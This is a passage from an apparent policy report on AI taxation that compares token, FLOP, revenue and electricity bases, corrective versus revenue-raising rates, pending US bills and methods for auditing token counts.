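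Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, compared taxing a factory's emissions with taxing its products. A tax on products alone can be best when monitoring emissions costs enough and, among other conditions, the factory has few ways to cut pollution except by producing less. AI seems to meet the first condition, because its harm is very hard to monitor, but not the second, because providers can greatly reduce that harm without selling less. They can check who their customers are, refuse certain requests, restrict an agent's access to passwords or require a person to approve risky steps. A flat tax on tokens would not reward them for any of these measures.

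The choice of base also affects which precautions are worth taking. Faivre and Cen compare two taxes on data centres. A tax on the electricity they use encourages them to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Similarly, a tax on an agent's permissions would encourage a business to withdraw those it doesn't need, even if the agent kept producing as many tokens as before.

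Switching to untaxed machines can cancel or even reverse the benefit of a tax. Suppose half the tokens a tax drives away from metered services reappear on untaxed machines. If metered use does $4 of harm per million tokens and untaxed use does $6, each million tokens that leaves the metered services prevents $4 of harm and causes an average of $3 elsewhere. The best tax is then $1 per million tokens. If untaxed use does $8 of harm, perhaps because nobody monitors it, the best tax is zero. More generally, the rate should equal the harm from the taxed activity minus the harm from whatever replaces it.

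Some switching stays within the taxed market. Mowshowitz warns that a fixed charge per request would push people from small models that call each other many times to the most powerful model available, which can do more with each request. He thinks any tax on use should be proportional to computation, to avoid encouraging needlessly long and elaborate requests. Such a tax would remove much of the advantage of bundling work into fewer requests.

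### New capabilities and repeated use

Some of the risk from AI doesn't depend on how much it is used, although the examples so far have assumed that more use means more harm. As noted in the earlier objection to a flat charge per FLOP, much of this risk comes from the first company to reach a new capability, because that company shows rivals what is possible and creates something worth stealing. The billionth customer request adds practically nothing to this risk.

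A token tax is a poor way to charge for a one-off risk. Suppose releasing a model creates $50 million of expected harm however much people use it, and the developer expects to sell 10 trillion tokens. A tax of $5 per million tokens would raise that amount, but it would discourage customers from using the model even though extra use does no further harm. A developer that sold only a tenth as many tokens would also pay just $5 million for the same risk. A single charge of $50 million at release would make the developer consider the risk before releasing the model, without discouraging later use. A fixed charge combined with a tax on use could cover both one-off risks and risks that grow with use.

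Mowshowitz would rather tax training than use, because he thinks everyday use has real benefits and "relatively low marginal risk". He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had proposed a small tax on requests that programs send to language models. Mowshowitz also argues that these requests are rarely the main cost of running an automated agent, so only a prohibitive tax would discourage many people from running one.

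Mowshowitz is probably right about the average request, but Slesinsky wanted to discourage people from running models in a loop, where nobody has to approve the next step. In an ordinary chat, the model stops after each reply, and the person can think about what to do next or close the window. Mowshowitz was also writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, before AISI tested larger token budgets. If an ability appears only when someone uses 30 million tokens on a task, the marginal risk of that use isn't low.

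Each use also adds a chance of harm. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten-million chance on each task of causing $10 million of damage to outsiders, so that each task does $1 of expected harm. Over a million independent tasks, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10 per cent, and over 10 million it is 63 per cent. Because each task adds the same $1, a flat tax per task matches the expected harm exactly. Even for a catastrophe that could happen only once, the task after the first million would add about 90 per cent as much risk as the first.

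Real tasks are less independent than this, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new model has a flaw that causes an accident about once in every thousand tasks. After 10,000 tasks without an accident, the chance that the flaw exists is below one in a million. Nearly all the risk is in the early tasks, so a tax should start high and fall as the model builds a safe record. But that record is only reassuring while conditions stay the same. A business that gives the agent new passwords may expose a flaw that never mattered before.

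Misuse is even less likely to fade with experience, because attackers look for new methods and each success can harm a new victim. But once a model has helped someone write a working attack program, that person can share it, and others can use it without sending the model another request. A tax on inference would apply to the tokens used to write the program but not to the copies.

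## Raising revenue and pricing risk call for different bases

So far, this report has favoured the tax levied closest to the harm and treated revenue as a by-product. Most AI tax proposals are instead meant to raise revenue, with any drop in AI use as a side effect. The choice of aim affects the tax base, the rate and who should be exempt.

### When a shrinking base is a success

Suppose an AI service's customers use 100 million tokens a day without a tax, and 5 million fewer for each dollar of tax per million tokens. Suppose also that every million tokens causes $16 of harm to outsiders.

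| Tax per million tokens | Million tokens used per day | Daily revenue | Daily harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $1,600 |
| $4 | 80 | $320 | $1,280 |
| $10 | 50 | $500 | $800 |
| $16 | 20 | $320 | $320 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

A finance minister seeking the most revenue would set the tax at $10. A tax that prices the harm would be $16, which raises $180 a day less and cuts use by four-fifths. If the harm were only $4, the corrective rate would be $4, and the minister would want to charge more than the harm justifies. The two rates match only if the harm happens to be $10.

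Safer use can widen the gap. If providers found a cheap way to cut the harm from $16 to $1 per million tokens and the tax fell with it, customers would use 95 million tokens a day instead of 20 million, and revenue would drop from $320 to $95 a day. That is about the best result a corrective tax can achieve, but it would leave a budget office that had planned on $320 with a shortfall. The Tax Policy Center sees this conflict in all the leading AI tax proposals. Slowing AI and raising money "pull in opposite directions", because a tax that sharply reduces use destroys its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

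### The Ramsey rule

The standard advice on raising money goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1927 how a government could collect a fixed sum while distorting people's choices as little as possible. Apart from the money it takes, a tax does damage when it stops someone from buying a thing they valued at more than it cost to make. For small taxes, the loss is roughly:

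loss ≈ ½ × e × t² × spending

Here t is the tax as a share of the price, and e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. In the simplest case, setting each t in inverse proportion to e raises the money with the least economic loss. The highest rates then fall on whatever people cut back on least when its price rises.

In a hypothetical example, an AI tutor and an AI photo editor each have $100 million of sales. A 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases of the tutor by 0.2 per cent and of the editor by 0.8 per cent. A 5 per cent tax on both raises about $10 million and causes about $125,000 of deadweight loss, the value lost when the tax deters purchases. Taxing the tutor at 8 per cent and the editor at 2 per cent raises about the same amount and causes $80,000 of deadweight loss.

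Because the loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, it's better to tax many things lightly than one thing heavily. Albrecht uses this to argue against taxing compute. Spending on compute is small compared with the whole economy, so a compute tax would need extremely high rates to fund anything like a basic income. He quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who takes job losses from AI seriously but thinks a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" and not much more.

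Diamond's formula ignores users who would never cut back, whereas the Ramsey rule gives nearly the opposite advice, because those users are ideal taxpayers for a finance ministry. If a ransom gang doesn't cut back when the price doubles, the tax fails to reduce the risk it poses but still collects dependable revenue from it, though only a little if the gang uses few tokens.

### Why a revenue tax exempts business and a risk tax can't

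Diamond worked with the economist James Mirrlees on a second result, which Albrecht considers probably the most important in the theory of taxation. They found that governments should tax what consumers buy, and not what businesses buy to make other things, so that firms can produce as efficiently as possible.

Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of compounds with an AI model for $100 or in a laboratory for $105. A 10 per cent tax on AI raises the price of using the model to $110, so the company uses the laboratory. Society wastes $5 and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished medicine would have raised money without changing how the company screened the compounds.

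Korinek and his co-author Lee Lockwood apply this to AI. According to Irwin and colleagues, they divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour's share of income falls a long way but people still do most of the consuming, so governments should lean on taxes on consumption. In the second, AI systems both produce and consume, and governments have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take each year. Their reason for wanting a new base is a limit on what taxes on labour can raise:

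maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε set at 1 for illustration, a rise in α from 40 to 80 per cent cuts the maximum from 37.5 to about 17 per cent of GDP.

In *AI Tax Policy*, the Tax Foundation notes that Korinek and Lockwood have advocated a range of taxes, including on token generation and robots. But they compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and they would exempt sales from one business to another. Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood by limiting their token tax to final consumption, so it would not cover a chatbot that one company sells to another. Albrecht remarks that this leaves an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services.

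That exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but none of these economists had catastrophic risk in mind, and a tax meant to price that risk would miss many of the deployments that matter most. In the earlier example of three customers, the bank whose agent holds administrator passwords to the payment system would pay nothing because it is a business, and the same is true of the retailer. A parent who asked for a bedtime story would pay the tax. The lone criminal would pay a cent or two if he bought his tokens as a private person, but nothing if he had registered a company.

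Diamond and Mirrlees's argument assumes that prices already include all costs, so it doesn't justify exempting the bank. Suppose the AI screening also imposes $8 of expected harm on outsiders. Its full cost is then $108, which makes the laboratory cheaper for society, and an $8 tax rightly makes the company switch. The coal in Pigou's kind of example was also a business input. A risk tax should therefore apply to business agents, and businesses should not be able to reclaim it as they reclaim value-added tax on their purchases.

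Two other features of the Irwin proposal would have to change for the same reason. Its tax would spare AI companies below a revenue threshold, and it could start only once AI profits reached transformative levels. A small provider with careless customer checks can do a lot of damage while earning little revenue, and may do so long before the industry is profitable.

### The live proposals

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay, from data-centre operators to heirs. Ramzanali wants taxes to do more than raise money, for example to discourage layoffs and check concentrated power, but none of his 34 headings is a charge on misuse or loss of control. ITEP, a tax policy institute in Washington, does list addressing "specific harms" as one of three broad uses of taxation, alongside distributing gains more fairly and giving the public a stake in the companies.

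The main proposals in US politics mostly aim at the other two uses. The table draws on Thomson Reuters' survey of the bills and on *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would charge | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 (Rep. Casar) | The value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | Public jobs |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 3 per cent of revenue from model use | Redistribution |
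| Sen. Wyden's draft | Gross receipts of US data-centre operators | Displaced workers |
| H.R. 10102 (Rep. Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| S. 4825 (Sen. Sanders) | Half the shares of large AI companies | Payments to the public, and a vote in the companies |

H.R. 10044 is the closest to a token tax. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models would owe the larger of two amounts each year: a percentage of the market value of the tokens they process, or a percentage of what they receive for AI services plus certain dealings with related companies. The rates start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue, and rise once U-4 unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking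 for work, passes 5 per cent. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

Representative Greg Casar told the New York Times, in an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the bill uses revenue as a second measure because companies might redefine the token to pay less. In practice, revenue would probably be the main measure. At the starting rates, the token calculation gives the larger sum only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. That could happen if a company gives away a lot of use, but a company that sells its tokens at the market price would pay a 3 per cent tax on revenue.

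All the receipts would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as child care and housing. The sponsors also claim, in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job. So the bill does have a corrective aim, but the harm it addresses is unemployment. It would be a poor charge for catastrophic risk because the rate would rise after a wave of layoffs but not after a wave of AI-assisted break-ins. The tax on one of the AISI hacking attempts that cost about $10 would be 30 cents.

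The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed levy of under 50 cents per million tokens instead. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) discusses his plan with Amodei's and treats the underlying question as one of revenue, asking what happens to the tax base when work moves from people to agents. A fixed levy would add more to the cost of long agent runs than a percentage would. AISI's $10 attempts used up to 50 million tokens, so the levy could add as much as $25 to an attempt if it counted every token. But a levy of 50 cents would double the price of a model that sells at 50 cents per million tokens and add only 2 per cent to the price of one that sells at $25. If the more expensive model is also the more dangerous one, a tax meant to price risk should do the opposite.

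Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax ownership by requiring each covered company to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50 per cent of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, though companies would owe more shares whenever they issued new ones to investors or staff. The bill covers businesses with over $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This is much wider than Osmonbekov's description of it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

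Once a company passes the threshold, running its models more dangerously does not increase the number of shares it owes. Any effect on safety would come from the votes attached to those shares. A seven-member commission would use the votes to promote goals that include public safety, and its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit without being liable for it. In *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, published by the LPE Project, the proposal's designers say that it gives the public a voice in the companies and ample revenue.

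Neither bill is close to becoming law. H.R. 10044 went to two House committees in August, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), and PRIA lists no vote on it. In November, Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what AI policy the new majority would pursue. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They would also need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

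### Objections, and which of them apply to risk

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, raises four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. Two of them concern revenue and jobs, and are largely irrelevant to a tax on risk. ITIF argues that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years. It also estimates that at most 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation. If ITIF is right, the case for H.R. 10044 is much weaker, but the expected harm from an agent with stolen passwords does not change.

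Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that if the forecasts of mass job losses are wrong, the tax will raise little money. That's a fair point about a rate tied to unemployment, but companies would still pay the starting rates.

ITIF's other two objections apply to any AI tax. The first is that higher costs would slow productivity, especially in smaller firms. A corrective tax is meant to stop uses that are worth less than the harm they do, so some of that loss is expected. If officials overestimate the harm, the loss has no offsetting benefit. The second objection is that investment would move abroad. Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax depends on where the customer is, so moving servers abroad does not avoid it. This is true of sales to domestic customers, but the tax would not affect a foreign attacker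 who uses a foreign provider to attack a domestic hospital.

Albrecht's objections are also mostly about revenue and growth. He argues that data centres are capital, that taxing capital discourages the investment that would make AI cheaper, and that firms would relabel their computing to escape any definition. He concedes that a compute tax might be sensible for someone who just wants less AI. He is sceptical of arguments from external costs in general, because people can assert whatever cost suits them. A tax on catastrophic risk has most trouble with this objection, since nobody can show that the right charge is $16 rather than $4. But a rate of zero is also a guess about the harm, and probably a bad one for agents that can break into networks.

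Many economists object to taxing business inputs and would rather raise corporate taxes, which let firms use as much AI as they like and then take a share of the profit. Casar replies that profits may have little to do with AI, while AI use should grow along with the layoffs. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, he adds that his tax works even if layoffs come before AI companies make a profit. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A similar argument applies to risk, since a company can do great harm while losing money.

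### Paying for oversight

Governments sometimes tax an industry for a third reason, to pay for overseeing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses. The base for this kind of levy only has to identify who creates the need for oversight and bring in the same amount each year. It doesn't have to track the harm from each use, and the levy should be too small to change what anyone does.

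Suppose an AI inspectorate costs $200 million a year and the companies it oversees have $100 billion of AI revenue. A levy of 0.2 per cent on that revenue would cover the cost. This is one-fifteenth of the starting revenue rate in H.R. 10044. If revenue doubled but the inspectorate's costs stayed the same, the rate should fall to 0.1 per cent.

Training compute looks better as a base for funding inspections than as a measure of danger. Inspectors have to test a very large model before release, however many people later use it, so a fee per large model would track their costs fairly well. A levy on revenue could cover the monitoring that grows with use. The number of incidents would be the worst base, because charging a company for each investigation would give it a reason to hide the accidents that inspectors most need to hear about.

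### One tax with two aims

A single tax can serve two aims to some extent, and it's possible to work out what the compromise costs. Suppose each dollar the tax raises lets the government cut some other tax that would have done λ dollars of damage. If h is the harm per unit, q the amount people still use, and s the fall in use for each extra dollar of tax, the best rate is:

t = (h + λ · q/s) / (1 + λ)

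When λ is zero, the government has no special need for money and the tax equals the harm. When h is zero, the formula reduces to the Ramsey rule. With λ at 0.25, the best rate for the service in the first table is $6 if the harm is $4 and $14 if it is $16.

So the more a government needs money, the more it raises the tax on mildly harmful activities and lowers it on very harmful ones. The dividing line is the rate at which revenue peaks, which is $10 in the example. If λ rose to 1, the rate on the $16 activity would fall to $12, and customers would use twice as much as under a purely corrective tax.

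The formula includes the harm, but a government that has come to depend on the revenue might ignore it. Suppose H.R. 10044 raised $3 billion a year, which is 3 per cent of $100 billion in AI sales, and each public job cost $75,000. The revenue would pay for 40,000 jobs, and the bill gives priority to permanent ones. If regulators then suspended a dangerous class of agents and AI sales halved, 20,000 of those jobs would lose their funding. Because the tax rate rises with unemployment, the programme would rely most on AI sales when its workers had the fewest other jobs available.

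Sanders's fund would spread the dependence to everyone. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports his estimate that it would at first pay about $1,000 a person each year. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value annually, so paying that to roughly 340 million Americans would require shares worth nearly $7 trillion. The fund could not sell the shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, including from companies that make no profit yet. Any safety rule that cut share prices by 40 per cent would eventually reduce every voter's payment by about $400 a year. The commission would have the votes to slow a company down, but the public, as owners, would directly lose income as a result.

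Irwin and colleagues fear that governments funded by AI instead of by workers would have less reason to look after their citizens, as states that live on oil money do. They take this as a reason to pass a token tax early, while governments still depend on their voters. It could equally be a reason to limit how much revenue governments raise from AI.

A government could protect a risk tax by keeping decisions about its rate separate from decisions about spending. A body with no claim on the receipts could set the rate from estimates of harm, and the money could go into the general budget, where no programme would depend on it. Jobs and oversight would then need their own funding. The funding for jobs could come from the taxes on capital income that the Tax Policy Center prefers.

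## Measuring inference: tokens, API calls, compute and revenue

Mark Cuban's levy would be based on tokens, Dario Amodei's would take a share of revenue, and H.R. 10044 would make companies calculate both and pay the larger sum. A tax on inference could also be based on requests, computing time or electricity. Ramzanali lists cloud computing and data-centre electricity as separate options. Companies already record all these quantities, usually for billing, so each looks easy to tax, but a provider can often lower the recorded amount without making its service any safer.

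### Who keeps the records

| Unit | Who records it now | How a tax office could check it | How to pay less for the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | The provider | Compare the provider's logs with customers' logs | Put more work into each call |
| Tokens | The provider | Compare reports with invoices, or inspect the model | Use longer tokens, or leave some out of the report |
| Accelerator-hours or FLOP | The cloud host | Compare reports with cloud bills and chip purchases | Use faster chips or more efficient software |
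| Electricity | The utility | Read the meter | Save power, or move to another jurisdiction |
| Revenue | The company's accountants | Carry out an ordinary tax audit | Give AI away, or sell it as part of something else |

An API call is a request that a customer's software sends to a provider's model. Calls are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of what the model did, since the model may translate a word in response to one call and reason for an hour about a computer network in response to another.

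Cloud hosts bill developers for accelerator-hours, the time they rent specialised AI chips. According to Irwin and colleagues, large hosts also record whether a customer is training a model or running one. Under a tax on hours, a provider that bought faster chips would owe less for the same work. A tax on the number of computing operations (FLOP) would avoid that, but officials would have to estimate that number from the type of chip and how busy it was.

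Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that an average query, with 750 tokens across prompt and reply, takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^19 FLOP used earlier, the tax on that query would be less than a hundredth of a cent. The tax on one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking attempts would be about $5 on the same model, if the model processed every token from scratch.

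Electricity is the easiest unit to verify because utilities already meter it. But a meter can't separate AI from other computing, a problem Faivre and Cen also raise. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on data centres' energy use, with larger centres paying more, as Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Bornstein and Bedi discuss Hebous and Vernon-Lin's earlier proposal for a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. They put an average query at 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours, so the tax would be less than two-thousandths of a cent per query.

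Hebous and Vernon-Lin's tax was aimed at emissions. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would penalise data centres that use clean energy and would encourage companies to relocate. Only the second objection applies to a tax on misuse or loss of control, because a data centre's energy source doesn't affect those risks.

Tax offices already know how to audit revenue, but they would have to decide which revenue comes from AI. An office-software company that adds a chatbot and raises its subscription price would have an incentive to claim that customers were paying for the other software. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing any firm that advertises an AI product as an AI firm. That might work for companies that want investors to notice their AI, but a provider with careless customer checks could avoid the tax by advertising its AI less.

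### Why a token is not a standard unit

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each family of models tends to have its own. Even a single tokenizer can allow several valid token counts for the same text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens. The provider could claim that the model used more, shorter tokens and bill for those, and the customer couldn't tell because they see only the text.

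Token counts vary much more between languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. With the newest commercial tokenizer in the test, the Amharic text took 6.8 times as many tokens as the English and the Yoruba text 3.1 times as many. The ratios depend on the text, and Câmara cites another audit, of programming lessons, in which the Yoruba ratio was about 2.4 with the same tokenizer. Older tokenizers produced higher ratios, up to 10 for Amharic.

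Câmara founded a company that builds language models and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but earlier researchers found similar gaps. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 languages and found that many speakers paid more for poorer results. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites work by Petrov and colleagues in which token costs varied by a factor of 2 to 15 between languages.

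At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a job that takes a million tokens in English would be 50 cents. The same job in Amharic could take 6.8 times as many tokens and be taxed $3.40, without being 6.8 times as risky. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his critique of Cuban's plan, David Friedman also argues that a flat charge would favour some providers over others for reasons unrelated to any harm.

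Providers can also redesign their tokenizers. If the average token became twice as long, a fixed tax per token would raise half as much from the same text. Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they expect better tokenizers to save energy too, but it would be a loophole in a tax on risk. Officials could close it by recounting everything with a reference tokenizer, though that would mean running customers' private conversations through it.

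Then there is the question of which tokens to count. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, separate five kinds:

- fresh input that the model has to process
- cached input, where the model reuses stored work from an earlier request
- tokens newly stored for later reuse
- reasoning, which the provider may hide from the customer
- output

Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and even less for cached input. Whether a tax counts input as well as output matters most for agents, which reread the record of their work at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps, reading a 100,000-token record and writing 500 new tokens each time, reads 10 million tokens and writes 50,000. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be about $5 if it covered both input and output, and 2.5 cents if it covered only output.

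A large model also does more computation per token than a small one. By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, each token takes about a trillion operations on their half-trillion-parameter model. A model a tenth of the size would need roughly a tenth as many, but a flat tax per token would be the same for both. Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and propose separate rates for different model families and languages.

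### Auditing the count

To enforce those rates, Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit, with the cloud companies that host AI models as intermediaries. In the first stage, the host would log token use in a way that protects customers' privacy, and officials would compare those logs with the developer's reports. In this black-box check, the auditor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not how it works.

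If that failed, the host would apply a norm rate, a charge based on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway and other countries that tax natural resources. If the norm rate failed too, the developer would legally have to open its generation process to outside auditors.

They admit that black-box checks and norm rates are both "unsolved problems", so at present only the inspection with full access would work. They want to use it only as a backstop, partly because companies will say it exposes their trade secrets.

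Norm rates are also better for raising revenue than for reducing risk. Under a norm rate, a run of 50 million tokens would owe the same as an average run, so the provider would save no tax by limiting long runs. The host may also not be independent, because some large developers run their own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a company that is both developer and host, but that company would then be checking itself.

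Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, conclude that token audits are unreliable when the evidence comes from the audited company, and recommend trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by an outsider. Each has costs:

- **Trusted hardware** runs a program in a protected part of the chip and signs a statement about what it ran. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that this moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer and does not extend to some AI chips, including TPUs and Trainium.
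- **A cryptographic proof** can show that a provider ran the registered model, without revealing the model. One of the most efficient systems needs 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt, according to *FlashProve-Next*. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single recorded run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours to prove and 46 seconds to check.
- **Re-execution** means running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. With this method, *DiFR* (2025) detects a provider that has swapped in a compressed version of a model within 300 output tokens. This would help officials apply different rates to different models, but the auditor needs a copy of the model, which closed providers don't give out.

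Officials could reduce the work involved by asking for proofs of only a few calls. Du and colleagues' system, TokenProv, lets a provider commit to its records when it handles a request and prove them later if an auditor asks. Its signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput stayed between 94 and 107 per cent of normal. If a provider misreported 1 per cent of its calls, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported call.

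Most of this research tries to protect customers from overcharging, whereas a company that owes a token tax wants to report too few tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues' test shows the difference. Their auditor sends a series of prompts to the provider and keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

new M = old M × (1 + λE)

E is the number of tokens the provider reports minus the auditor's estimate for the same text, and λ sets how much weight each reply gets. The auditor flags the provider when M passes 20, which keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5 per cent. In the experiments, this took fewer than about 70 replies. But if a provider under-reports, E is negative on average and M tends to shrink, so the test would rarely catch the under-reporting. Reversing the sign of E might fix this. The auditor would still need the probabilities the model gives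 to each possible next token, which a closed provider would have to disclose.

A simpler way to cheat is to leave calls out of the report, and sampling the provider's own list won't reveal them. TokenProv can expose a missing call if another company in the chain submits its own signed record. That should work for bills, where customers and providers have opposing interests, but with a tax both may gain if a call goes unreported. Business customers do keep invoices to deduct the expense, but free use doesn't generate any.

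The host's records of computing time would provide a separate check on the number of tokens a provider reports. If the provider's chips did enough work for three trillion tokens and it reported one trillion, officials would know to ask about the rest, though training or wasted capacity might explain some of the difference. An effective token tax would therefore probably need records of computation as well.

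### A fixed sum or a percentage

A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would equal 2.5 per cent of the output price of Claude Opus 5.5 ($20 per million tokens) and about 24 per cent of the launch output price of Mistral Large 4 ($2.09). At those prices, a 3 per cent tax on revenue would charge 60 cents per million output tokens for Claude and about 6 cents for Mistral. The AI Daily Brief reports that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on token charges, which would add $2 for Claude and about 21 cents for Mistral.

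The two kinds of tax also respond differently when prices fall:

| Price per million tokens | Fixed levy | Levy as a share of the price | Tax at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50 cents | 2.5 per cent | 60 cents |
| $2 | 50 cents | 25 per cent | 6 cents |
| 20 cents | 50 cents | 250 per cent | 0.6 cents |

Friedman claims that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. He argues that a fixed levy would therefore soon be far larger than the price, and that a levy the government kept lowering to match would raise very little. Epoch AI estimates a much slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, in the cost of a given capability. The AI Daily Brief itself wrote in May 2026 that token prices were rising. These claims may describe different things, since an old capability can get cheaper while the newest models cost more per token.

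Friedman's objection is weaker against a corrective tax. If a million tokens cause $4 of expected harm, the tax should be $4 whether they sell for $20 or 20 cents. Still, a tax many times larger than the price would give customers a strong reason to avoid it. HeadTopics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure* reports a warning from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, that customers would switch to foreign services. It also reports Cuban's estimate that his levy could raise up to $10 billion a year. At 50 cents per million tokens, raising $10 billion would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the levy counts cached input.

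Percentage taxes work badly with subscriptions, because someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would owe 60 cents at 3 per cent whether they sent ten messages or ten thousand. Large customers that negotiate discounts would owe less per token than small ones, and a free service would owe nothing. One compromise would be a percentage of the price with a minimum per million tokens. The tax would then be higher on expensive models, which are often more capable, and the minimum would cover free and heavily discounted use.

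### The dispute over FLOP and tokens

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, although they concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. Suppose a model needs F operations to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website, and its developer then halves the operations needed to produce the same tokens. The code is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work, but the FLOP tax halves while the token tax stays the same. Irwin and colleagues therefore consider tokens a more stable measure of economic value.

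Their example only works with a fixed charge per token, but the tax they propose is a percentage of the provider's bill. If the developer passed on its savings by halving the price, the tax on each token would halve too.

The example also shows a weakness of FLOP as a measure of risk. If the 1,000 tokens were malicious code, they would do as much damage at F/2 as at F, but at F/2 the developer could produce twice as many on the same chips for the same total tax. Tokens have a similar fault because models also learn to reach the same answer with less text, as with the mathematics problems mentioned earlier.

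| Change | FLOP tax on one task | Fixed token tax on one task | Risk from that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs half the computation per token | Halves | No change | No change |
| The model reaches the same answer in half the tokens | Roughly halves | Halves | No change |
| The customer switches to a model ten times larger | Rises about tenfold | No change | Probably rises |
| The provider turns off its monitoring | Little or no change | No change | Rises |

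Officials could correct much of the efficiency problem by regularly updating the tax rate per FLOP. If the computation needed for a typical task halved in a year, they would double the rate. A company that improved faster than average would still pay less than it should, but updating one rate is simpler than setting a separate token rate for every model family and language.

FLOP is also better than tokens for comparing models at a given moment, because larger models do more computation per token and are usually more capable. A token tax could copy this by charging more for larger models, but a rate proportional to parameter count would make it almost the same as a FLOP tax. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes. For pricing risk, a FLOP charge with a regularly updated rate looks better than a flat charge per token.

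## Road charging by distance as a precedent

Technology has eroded a tax base before. For decades, governments charged drivers for the roads mainly by taxing fuel, which was a workable proxy for driving because most cars burned roughly similar amounts per mile. As engines improved and hybrids spread, cars went further on each litre, so drivers paid less tax per mile. Governments could make up for that by raising the rate per litre, much as they could keep raising a rate per FLOP, but drivers of electric cars buy no petrol and so pay no tax on it, however high the rate.

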